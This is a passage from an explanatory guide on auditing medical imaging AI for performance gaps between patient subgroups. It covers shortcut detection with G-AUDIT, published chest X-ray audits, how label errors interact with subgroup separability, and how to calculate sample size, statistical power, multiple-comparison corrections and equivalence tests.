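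The seed check can help a developer choose a remedy. If a group's score varies widely between seeds, the developer can add more varied images of that group or average the predictions of several models. If the score is equally poor with every seed, the cause is more likely to be a shortcut, wrong labels or scans that are harder to read.

### Audit the dataset for shortcuts

More data of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, so the developer also needs to examine the dataset itself. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called G-AUDIT. The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. G-AUDIT ranks recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, by their risk of becoming shortcuts. It doesn't need a finished diagnostic model, so a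 developer can run it before retraining.

The first step is to measure each attribute's utility, which is how much knowing the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis. G-AUDIT uses mutual information:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of two scanners, 80% of the training scans from one and 20% from the other came from ill patients. Half of all scans came from ill patients, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Knowing the scanner lowers it to 0.72 bits, which gives the scanner a utility of 0.28. G-AUDIT then corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

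The second step measures detectability, or how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The developer splits the dataset into several parts, trains a network to predict the attribute using all but one part, and tests it on the remaining part. The developer repeats this until each part has been used for testing, which gives a prediction for every image. The developer then calculates detectability as the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

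This step can give misleading results when the disease itself changes the image. If one clinic sees most of the cancers, a network could predict the clinic just by recognising cancer. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and benign images, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the clinic.

The final step is to plot the two measures against each other. Attributes that are high on both are of most concern, because they predict the diagnosis and a network can find them in the image. The table shows the results for a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, after the team left out those with missing attributes.

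| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the top three attributes. Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions, but the networks could still recover the original height and width. The team suggests that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

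The scores don't show how much harm a shortcut could do, so G-AUDIT has an optional test. The developer adds an artificial mark to the training images, varies how often it matches the diagnosis, and trains a diagnostic model at each setting. The developer then tests each model on images where the mark always points to the wrong diagnosis. For the skin images, the diagnostic model was a Swin transformer, a relative of the ViT. A mark as useful as the top three attributes lowered AUROC by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because the mark is perfectly visible and always misleading in the test.

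*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for images only, tested the approach with hundreds of trained models and reliably found artificial marks that were almost invisible. A high rank is still only a reason to investigate, because the attribute may be a legitimate sign of the disease. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts. The developer must also test whether the trained model uses the attribute.

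A low rank in the audit doesn't rule out a gap either. Skin colour ranked last because it barely helped predict malignancy in these images, but a model trained on few cancers on dark skin could still miss them more often. Developers therefore still need the patient count and the group curves. The audit also excludes images with missing attributes, so it could entirely omit a clinic that records little about its patients.

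## How is a subgroup audit carried out, and when does it mislead?

A subgroup audit tests whether a model performs differently across groups of patients or images. The auditor fixes the groups, the decision threshold and the largest acceptable gap in advance, then compares the model's errors in each group, using patients whose data were not used to develop it. Even a careful audit can mislead, because the size of a gap depends on the performance measure used, and label errors can harm every group equally without producing a gap.

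### Decide before looking

Almost any model will do badly on some group by chance. An auditor who chooses the groups, threshold and measure after seeing the results can therefore almost always find a gap or avoid finding one. Few researchers guard against this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review of 78 studies, found that only 11 included an audit by the mothers' characteristics and none had stated beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable.

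An audit should define its groups precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025), the Radiological Society of North America's summary of an article in one of its journals, advises against merging separate categories such as race and ethnicity. Broad groups can also hide differences. In one example from the article, underdiagnosis rates often varied more between ethnic groups within one racial category than between racial categories.

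The audit should use the threshold the clinic will use. If the clinic has not chosen one, the auditor can choose one using separate validation patients and then keep it fixed.

The main measure depends on what the model is for. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose it for several hospital prediction tools by asking what action each score triggers and what harm each kind of error causes. For a model that sorts a queue of X-rays, the main harm is missed disease, so the auditor would compare sensitivity. False alarms matter more for a model that prompts doctors to prescribe antibiotics than for one that sorts a queue.

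The largest tolerable gap is a clinical judgement, which is easier to make when the gap is expressed as a number of patients rather than a percentage. If a hospital sees 400 ill patients from a group each year, a gap of 5 percentage points in sensitivity means 20 more missed cases a year. The auditor then compares the confidence interval for the gap with this limit. The model passes if the interval lies entirely within the limit and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive, even if the gap is statistically significant.

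### Match the groups, then measure

If the Black patients in a test set are younger than the White patients, a performance gap between age groups can look like a gap between races. Differences in disease prevalence between groups also distort accuracy and AUPRC. Auditors can reduce both problems by resampling the test patients so that every group has the same age mix and disease prevalence, as Khan and colleagues did for prevalence on CheXpert.

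Matching can also hide a gap that patients experience. If a model misses more disease in younger people, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, then the model misses more disease in Black patients, even if age fully explains the difference. Matched results help explain the gap, but an auditor should also report the unmatched results because they describe what happens in the clinic.

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, illustrate the procedure with a CNN that detects pneumonia. Before training, they set aside 1,000 X-rays, with 250 ill and 250 healthy patients of each sex. They trained the network five times with different random seeds, averaged the five scores for each patient, and applied one threshold, chosen on validation patients, to both sexes.

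They then repeated the training with two corrections. One put equal numbers of ill and healthy men and women in every training batch. The other, adversarial training, penalized the network for encoding sex. The gaps below are men's scores minus women's, with 95% intervals. AUROC is in percent.

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 88.2 | 83.7 | 4.5 (0.2 to 9.1) | 2.6 (−1.8 to 6.9) |
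| Sensitivity | 82.0% | 80.0% | 2.0 (−4.9 to 9.0) | 5.6 (−0.6 to 12.2) |
| Specificity | 78.0% | 70.7% | 7.3 (0.6 to 14.5) | 2.5 (−5.4 to 9.9) |
| Brier score | 0.140 | 0.170 | −0.030 (−0.060 to −0.003) | −0.021 (−0.050 to 0.007) |

(The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counted as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Lower is better.)

Before the correction, the model raised 73 false alarms among the 250 healthy women and 55 among the 250 healthy men. In a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the same rates would produce about 264 false alarms per 1,000 women and 198 per 1,000 men. The correction narrowed the gap in false alarms but widened the gap in missed disease. An auditor would call the corrected model fairer if the main measure were specificity, but might call it less fair if it were sensitivity. The intervals are wide enough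 that chance could explain either change.

Haupt and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, or redrawing the test patients at random (here 10,000 times) and recalculating the gap each time. The auditor should redraw patients rather than images, because two X-rays of one person carry less information than X-rays of two people. Resampling to match the groups doesn't add information. If an auditor copies 20 patients five times each, the group still contains only 20 people.

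The auditor also needs to check calibration in each group. A common method sorts the group's patients into bins by score, then calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of the group in the bin) × |share who are ill − average score|

Suppose a model gives half the patients in a group scores of about 20%, but 30% of them are ill. It gives the other half scores of about 60%, and 60% of them are ill. The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percentage points. Roy and colleagues also calculate the error in the worst bin, 10 points here, because the average can be low even when one range of scores is badly wrong.

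Calibration is best measured on the clinic's natural mix of patients. Suppose a model is well calibrated in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, so 30% of the patients it scores at 30% have it. If the auditor resamples the test set until half the patients have the disease, the odds of disease at every score rise ninefold, and 79% of the patients scored at 30% will have it. The model would look badly calibrated only because of the resampling.

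### Combinations of attributes

An audit that checks one attribute at a time can miss a gap between groups defined by two attributes. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for White men, 90% for White women, 90% for Black men and 80% for Black women, and the test set has 100 ill patients in each group. Sensitivity is then 85% for men, women, Black patients and White patients. An auditor would find the 10-point gap only by comparing groups defined by both race and sex.

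Combining two sexes, four age bands and three racial groups gives 24 subgroups. Comparing one reference subgroup with the other 23 at the usual 5% significance level would produce about one false finding on average, even if the model performed equally well on all of them. The auditor should therefore name the most important combinations in advance, correct for the number of tests, and treat any other gap as something to check on new patients.

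### CheXzero and three radiologists

In 2025, Yang and colleagues audited CheXzero, a transformer, on five chest X-ray datasets. CheXzero uses a ViT-B/32, which cuts images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Its developers started from the weights of CLIP, OpenAI's model for linking images with text, and trained the model on MIMIC-CXR X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. To look for pneumonia, CheXzero compares an X-ray with two sentences, one saying that the patient has pneumonia and one saying that the patient doesn't.

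The five datasets were MIMIC-CXR (357,167 images), CheXpert (223,458), PadChest (160,736), CXR-14 (112,120) and VinDr (5,323). All recorded age and sex, but only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert recorded race. The team mainly compared underdiagnosis rates.

To compare CheXzero with radiologists, the team used 666 CheXpert images that three board-certified radiologists had already read. Overall, CheXzero did about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 91.7% for an enlarged central chest outline, 93.8% for fluid around the lungs and 91.9% for lung opacity. But its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' average for all three findings. The team measured these gaps between women and men, patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, Black patients and White patients, and Black women and White men.

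Comparing the model with radiologists on the same images is a useful control. If the model's gap arose only because one group's disease was harder to see, the radiologists should have had a similar gap. Their gaps were smaller, which suggests that something else also contributes.

The comparison by race is much weaker than one would expect from 666 images, which came from only 500 examinations. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 36 images of Black patients, including perhaps 15 of Black women, and only some of those would show any given finding. So few images can't support the paper's P values, which are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶. The team probably treated its 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations.

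Averaging the three radiologists also reduces the chance variation in their gaps, but not in CheXzero's. The team reports similar results on VinDr, which is eight times larger. This strengthens the evidence on age and sex, but not on race, which VinDr doesn't record.

Yang and colleagues found that, on MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero more often gave a false "no finding" to women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, as in the older audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. The groups were large, but the reported sizes are for the whole dataset, so the test probably included images used to train CheXzero. Disease prevalence also differed significantly between groups, and Yang and colleagues don't describe any matching to account for this.

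The PadChest audit covered 48 findings, each with more than 100 images. The sex gap in underdiagnosis exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and the age gap exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The reported interval was 22.5 to 26.0 points, but this finding had only 102 images, and if half came from women, the margin of error would be closer to 15 or 20 points either way. For tracheostomy tubes, the age gap was 100 points, so CheXzero missed the tube in every patient in one age group and in none in the other. A gap that large usually means that at least one group was very small.

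Yang and colleagues also audited a DenseNet, a CNN trained on disease labels, whose AUROC for "no finding" was 84%, compared with CheXzero's 85%. CheXzero had smaller gaps than the CNN on MIMIC-CXR test images but generally larger ones on the four outside datasets. An auditor who tested only on MIMIC-CXR would therefore have chosen CheXzero as the fairer model, even though the CNN was usually fairer on the other datasets. The models differed in both design and training method, so the difference in gaps can't be attributed to either one. The team also did not vary how much training CheXzero had, so the audit can't show whether under-training caused its gaps.

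### An earlier audit of a foundation model

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited CXR Foundation, a Google model pre-trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Google's documentation describes the model as a CNN (EfficientNet-L2), so this audit is not direct evidence about ViTs.

The researchers trained three small classifiers on the model's frozen features, using 76,205 CheXpert X-rays, and tested them on 38,240 others. They resampled the test images to match race, age and disease prevalence across groups. For each classifier, they chose the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients, which makes it easy to spot any group with a rate well above or below 20%.

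Youden's J combines the two kinds of error. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For "no finding", the classifiers' J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For fluid around the lungs, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. A DenseNet-121 trained directly on CheXpert performed better overall and had smaller gaps between groups.

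That comparison favoured the DenseNet because all its weights could be adjusted to CheXpert, while the foundation model stayed frozen. Google released only the foundation model's features, not its weights, so the researchers could not fine-tune it. They acknowledge that freezing may explain part of the difference.

More than 700,000 of the pre-training X-rays came from India. Glocker and colleagues suggest this may have contributed to the gaps between racial groups. Glocker warns in RSNA's *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* that a large dataset alone doesn't guarantee a fairer model.

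### When measures disagree

In *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025) audited nine models on 814 patients. The models, entered by nine teams in the final phase of a challenge, scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays using the mRALE scale, which runs from 0 to 24. The model with the fewest gaps between subgroups on one measure could have several on another.

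Their first measure was weighted kappa, the agreement between the model's scores and the radiologists', with errors penalized by their square. The second was the difference between subgroups in sensitivity for moderate or severe disease (a score above 4). The third was the average of the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate. The researchers counted a gap in kappa if it was statistically significant, and a gap on either of the other measures if it exceeded 10 percentage points.

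The table shows how many of the 12 groups had a gap relative to the largest group in their category. The models are ordered by overall kappa.

| Model | Kappa | Sensitivity | Average of both error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The winner had no gaps in kappa but three on each of the other measures. The runner-up had almost the reverse.

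Kappa and sensitivity respond to different mistakes. If a patient's true score is 5 and the model gives 4, kappa barely changes, but the model has missed a case of moderate disease. If the true score is 20 and the model gives 12, kappa falls much more, but sensitivity doesn't change because both scores are above the cut-off of 4. This may explain why the models did worse on different groups depending on the measure. Eight of the nine models had significantly worse kappa for patients aged 75 or over, who tended to have more severe disease. Seven had lower sensitivity for patients under 30, who tended to have milder disease and so were more likely to be close to the cut-off.

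Seven models also had lower sensitivity for Black patients. Patients under 30 and Black patients each made up about 8% of the shared training data, compared with 18% and 17% of the test set. The models may therefore have been under-trained for these groups, although several teams used additional training data.

Chance probably produced some of the gaps in the table. With 12 groups and nine models, there were 108 tests of kappa, and about five would be significant by chance even if no real gaps existed. Drukker and colleagues found 15 significant gaps and did not correct for the number of tests. For the other two measures, they counted a gap if its middle estimate exceeded 10 points, even if part of the interval did not. Only 33 patients were 85 or older.

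The abbreviation "EOD" can refer to two different measures. Drukker and colleagues use it for equal opportunity difference, which is the gap in sensitivity alone. In *KAISEN*, Roy and colleagues use it for equalized odds difference, which is the gap in sensitivity or the gap in false-positive rate, whichever is larger. For the pneumonia model that Haupt and colleagues audited, the first EOD is 2.0 points and the second is 7.3. If the limit were 5 points, and judging by these estimates alone, the model would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

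### When faulty labels hide the harm

Finding no performance gap between groups doesn't prove that a model is fair. A group may have been too small to reveal a gap, or errors in the training labels may have lowered performance equally for everyone. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) explain in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* how label errors in one group can also lower performance in the others. "Subgroup separability" in the title means how easily a network can tell a patient's group from an image.

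A model trained on faulty labels learns to predict the label, not the disease. Its score for a scan approaches

P(labelled ill | scan) = Σ P(labelled ill | scan, group) × P(group | scan)

where the sum runs over the groups. The last term is separability. If the scan reveals the group, the model can learn a different rule for each one. If it doesn't, the model has to average the rules.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and a quarter of the ill patients in Group B are wrongly labelled healthy in the training data. Among scans of a certain appearance, 55% of patients in both groups are ill, but the labels mark 55% as ill in Group A and only 41% in Group B. At a threshold of 50%, a model that can distinguish the groups flags these scans in Group A but not in Group B, so an auditor with correct test labels can find the gap in missed disease. A model that can't distinguish the groups scores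 all these scans at 48% and flags none, so it misses disease in both groups and the gap is zero.

Jones and colleagues measured separability in 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. The AUROC for recognising the group ranged from 64% for sex in retinal photographs to 99% for sex in chest X-rays. In their experiment on label errors, described earlier, neither group lost a significant amount of accuracy where separability was below 90%. This supports the prediction that no gap appears between groups when separability is low, but it does not demonstrate harm to both groups.

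*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* trained a small CNN to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. In one version of the experiment, the researchers divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart. In another, they grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the mammography machine, which a network could identify perfectly. They changed the labels in one group at a time, marking 30% of its patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense.

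They then set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10% on validation images, using either correct labels or labels with the same errors. The table shows sensitivity, in percent, measured against the correct labels.

| Group with faulty training labels | Labels used to set the threshold | Random groups 1 / 2 / 3 | Fujifilm / GE / Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 91.6 / 91.3 / 91.5 | 92.3 / 91.4 / 91.5 |
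| Random group 1 | Correct | 91.0 / 91.2 / 91.2 | – |
| Random group 1 | Faulty | 82.6 / 82.8 / 82.6 | – |
| Fujifilm (3% of images) | Correct | – | 75.0 / 90.7 / 91.4 |
| Hologic (89% of images) | Correct | – | 93.8 / 94.3 / 89.8 |
| Hologic (89% of images) | Faulty | – | 84.4 / 82.8 / 51.8 |

Label errors in one random group lowered sensitivity by about 9 points in all three groups when the threshold was also set using faulty labels. Sensitivity differed between the groups by only 0.2 points, so an auditor looking only at gaps would have found nothing wrong. Setting the threshold with correct labels restored almost all of the lost sensitivity. When the errors were in Fujifilm images, which the network could recognise, most of the harm stayed in that group.

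*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that outline structures in images. Label errors appeared as a performance gap between groups when the network could tell the groups apart, and as a general loss of performance when it could not.

The audit's test labels may also be wrong. Suppose a group has 100 ill patients, the test labels mark 25 of them as healthy, and the model flags 90% of all 100. Its measured sensitivity is still 90%, but 22 or 23 of its correct answers count as false alarms. The auditor would see lower specificity in that group and might blame the model for errors in the labels.

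An auditor can reduce the risk by training a network to recognise each group. If the network can't do this, a gap of zero is poor evidence that the labels are sound. The auditor should then also check each group's sensitivity against a minimum set in advance, and have experts relabel a random sample from every group.

### When a model can recognise race

Some researchers have looked for bias by testing how well a classifier can predict patients' race, sex or age from a model's features, which takes little work because it needs no diagnostic labels. Yang and colleagues did this for CheXzero with 480 X-rays balanced by age, sex and race. A simple classifier recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 78%, while three radiologists did little better than guessing. The team suggests that this information might drive the gaps in underdiagnosis. In the 2024 experiment on 3,456 chest X-ray CNNs, models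 with more demographic information in their features tended to have wider gaps.

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues found no such pattern. Some of their MIMIC-CXR classifiers used only the summary vector from the last layer of the frozen RAD-DINO. Others used attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each patch, with features from four of the 12 layers. They then trained separate classifiers to recognise race from the same features, and compared the groups on a test set matched for disease prevalence. The figures below are AUROCs in percent, and those for race give the range across Asian, Black and White patients.

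| Features and classifier | Recognising race | Detecting pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, linear classifier | 87.6–89.3 | 79.1 |
| Last layer, small network | 77.1–83.1 | 81.2 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2–5 | 86.4–88.0 | 83.9 |
| Attention pooling, layers 9–12 | 95.0–95.4 | 85.2 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2, 3, 11 and 12 | 93.9–94.5 | 84.2 |
| Attention pooling, layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 94.3–94.6 | 85.5 |

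The largest gaps came with layers 2–5, which encoded race most weakly of the four attention-pooling versions. This doesn't show that weaker encoding causes wider gaps, because the version with layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 encoded race strongly and also had some of the widest gaps.

The X-ray view results are a clearer example. Every version could tell frontal from side views almost perfectly, yet the gaps between views generally narrowed from the linear classifier to the small network to attention pooling.

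The two sets of findings may be compatible because they concern different gaps. The 2024 experiment compared underdiagnosis rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues compared only AUROC. A model that used race to lower one group's scores uniformly would change the gap in underdiagnosis but not the gap in AUROC. Gupta and colleagues tested only one dataset and acknowledge that relying on AUROC is a limitation. Their result shows that race recognition can't predict gaps in AUROC, but it leaves open whether race recognition can help predict gaps in underdiagnosis.

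Race recognition may be more useful as a reason to check the labels. After Jones and colleagues mislabelled ill patients in one group, their models encoded more information about group membership in datasets where the groups were easier to tell apart. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. If a model recognises race unusually well, an auditor could therefore have experts relabel some of the scans, but only comparing error rates can show whether the model performs worse for a particular group.

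## How many patients must a test set hold to reveal a gap?

An audit needs about 197 ill patients in each group to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%, and about 683 to distinguish 90% from 85%. If 5% of patients have the disease, each group must include about 3,940 patients for the first comparison and 13,660 for the second. Many subgroups are far smaller, so an audit that finds no gap may have had too few patients to detect one.

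### False alarms, power and the smallest detectable gap

Even if a model detects disease equally well in women and men, its measured sensitivities will differ a little because the test set contains only a sample of each group. A significance test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if no real gap existed. Auditors usually report a gap when this chance is below 5%, so they accept a false alarm in about one of every 20 tests where no real gap exists.

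Power is the chance that the test finds a real gap of a given size. A common target is 80%, at which one audit in five would miss such a gap. The smallest detectable gap is the smallest real gap that the test would find with the chosen power.

For two groups with equal numbers of ill patients, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of ill patients per group and p₁ and p₂ are the two true sensitivities. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Their sum squared is about 7.85.

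To detect a gap between 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or 197 patients after rounding up. For a gap between 90% and 85%, it gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or 683. Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes about three and a half times as many patients.

The same formula gives the smallest detectable gap for an existing test set. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90% in the better-served group.

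| Ill patients per group | Patients per group at 5% prevalence | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 22 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 15 points |
| 200 | 4,000 | 10 points |
| 500 | 10,000 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4 points |

With 50 ill patients per group, an audit would have only a 29% chance of finding a real 10-point gap.

Specificity is measured on healthy patients, who are much easier to find. At 5% prevalence, about 208 patients per group are enough to tell a specificity of 90% from one of 80%. A test set large enough to compare false alarms between groups can therefore be far too small to compare missed disease.

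A test set can also measure each group fairly precisely and still be too small to compare them. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of 5 points takes 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex, or 1,399 patients of each sex if 10% have the disease. They judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis X-ray datasets might be too small. Even a dataset that met the target could reliably reveal only sex gaps of about 12 points or more.

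### Unequal groups and other measures

Real groups are rarely equal in size. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of patients when a share s comes from the first group:

total = 7.85 × [v₁/s + v₂/(1 − s)] / (expected gap − tolerated gap)²

For sensitivity, each group's v is p(1 − p) divided by the disease prevalence. At 5% prevalence, v is 1.8 for a group with 90% sensitivity and 3.2 for one with 80%. If the group with 80% sensitivity makes up 10% of the patients, the audit needs about 26,700 patients, compared with about 7,900 if the groups are equal in size. Even with an unlimited number of patients from the larger group, the audit would need 126 ill patients from the smaller one.

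The most efficient split takes more patients from the group whose results vary more. Here, 57% would come from the worse-served group, but the test set would need only about 2% fewer patients than with equal groups.

An audit needs more patients if the hospital tolerates a small gap. If the hospital accepts a gap of up to 5 points, showing that a true 10-point gap exceeds this limit takes 785 ill patients per group, compared with 197 to show that there is any gap at all.

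For other measures, v changes because they are calculated on different patients. For specificity, v is p(1 − p) divided by the share of patients who are healthy. For precision, the divisor is the share of patients the model flags. For the share flagged, v is just p(1 − p), because every patient counts. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts income from US census data. Detecting its 11-point gap in sensitivity would take 1,379 people, while detecting a 0.3-point gap in negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are right) would take 846,671.

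These calculations require a guess at each group's performance, which can come from the developer's data or a small pilot study. A cautious auditor tries several plausible values and plans for the largest test set they require.

### When the usual test breaks down

The standard formula assumes that measured sensitivities follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when a group has few errors. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the test to suit the group. Applied to sensitivity, the method uses four counts: detected and missed patients in the group, and detected and missed patients among everyone else. If every count is at least 30, the auditor uses an ordinary large-sample test; otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. At a sensitivity of 90%, a group needs about 300 ill patients before it has 30 missed ones, so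 most small groups would get the Bayesian test.

The Bayesian test starts from a neutral assumption, equivalent to adding one detected and one missed patient to each group. It then draws thousands of pairs of sensitivities that fit the data and finds the range containing the middle 95% of the differences within pairs. If that range excludes zero, the auditor reports a gap.

Suppose the model detects disease in 9 of 12 ill patients in a small group and in 450 of 500 ill patients outside it. The measured gap is 15 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 points worse for the small group to 1 point better. The auditor can't conclude that a gap exists, and has even less basis for ruling one out.

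A group can be too small for a test to reveal a gap. Suppose a model marks 10% of all patients for urgent reading. Even if it treats a group of 35 patients like any other, the chance that it marks none of them is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. In a smaller group that chance is higher, so the test would not reveal a gap even if the model marked nobody. This matches the limit of 35 people that Ferrara and colleagues calculated, though they tested their method on data about criminal reoffending and income, not on medical images.

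### How small the groups are in practice

*KAISEN* shows that dividing a large dataset into subgroups can leave few patients in many of them. It audits clinical risk models, not imaging models, on synthetic patient records. Roy and colleagues generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 disease tasks and divided the test patients by 15 attributes and three combinations of attributes. The median subgroup had 308 test patients, and 54 of the 78 subgroups had fewer than 500. The smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

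The paper's general power table is unsafe for planning because two of its columns conflict. For 8,000 patients per group, it lists 73% power to find a 5-point gap but a smallest detectable gap of 1.6 points. With 73% power at 5 points, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power must be larger than 5 points, at about 5.4. The text also gives the power at 8,000 patients as about 80%, not 73%. The columns may conflict because the power column covers only ill patients while the other covers all patients.

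Roy and colleagues also calculated a separate limit for each attribute from the number of ill patients in its smallest group. These limits do agree with their formula and are more informative. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 ill patients, so the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the models treated age groups equally.

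Small groups can also make a larger gap look less serious than a smaller one. The race gap averaged 27 points but was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while a 19-point gap by food security was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine ill patients, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group.

Real records have the same problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a test set of 50,650 admissions. In nine of 158 subgroups, the difference between the models' AUROCs was statistically distinguishable from a preset minimum. Only one of the nine, patients with heart diagnoses, was large enough for adequate power. In simulations, very small subgroups also produced too many detections, so a significant result in such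 a subgroup deserves extra caution.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests many subgroups has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each subgroup with all other patients.

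With 20 comparisons, the correction requires each P value to be below 0.25%. Telling 90% sensitivity from 80% then takes 374 ill patients per group, nearly twice as many as without the correction.

Less strict corrections exist. Suppose five comparisons give P values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300.

| Correction | How it works | Gaps reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Compares every P value with 0.05/5 = 0.01 | 1 |
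| Holm–Bonferroni | Compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Finds the last P value, in rising order, that is no more than its rank × 0.01, and reports it and all smaller ones | 4 |

The first two limit the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, so it is better suited to listing groups to investigate.

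Auditors can also make fewer comparisons. Comparing 24 subgroups in pairs takes 276 tests, but comparing one reference subgroup with the others takes 23. *meval*, a set of audit tools for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), compares each subgroup with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it, so it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. It also applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

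Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that chance inflates the measured gap between the best and worst groups, along with other common summaries of group differences. For example, if a model's true sensitivity is 90% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 ill patients, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities is about 13 percentage points. Bootstrapping the gap doesn't remove the inflation, because redrawing the patients adds more noise.

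Lum and colleagues instead estimate how much the groups truly vary:

true variance = observed variance − average variance due to sampling

The bootstrap estimate of variance subtracts a second correction. On an income dataset, standard measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimate did not. The corrected variance can't identify the worst-served group, so an auditor still needs each group's score and interval.

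### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

A standard significance test assumes that the model performs equally well across groups unless the data give strong evidence otherwise. A small audit provides little evidence either way, so a developer who tests fewer patients is more likely to report no significant difference even when a gap exists.

In an equivalence test, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption, that the true gap is at least as large as the preset limit, or margin, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. In practice, the auditor applies the pass rule from the previous section to a 90% confidence interval, not a 95% one, because the method runs two one-sided tests at 5% each. The invented audits below use a margin of 5 points in either direction.

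| Ill patients per group | Sensitivities | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% and 84% | Not significant | −5 to 17 points | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 90% and 88% | Significant | 0.4 to 3.6 points | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 90% and 80% | Significant | 7 to 13 points | Gap exceeds the margin |

The ordinary test would make the first model look fairer than the second, although the first could have a gap of 17 points and the second almost certainly has a gap of less than 4 points.

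Showing equivalence takes a large test set. If both true sensitivities are 90%, an audit with a 5-point margin needs

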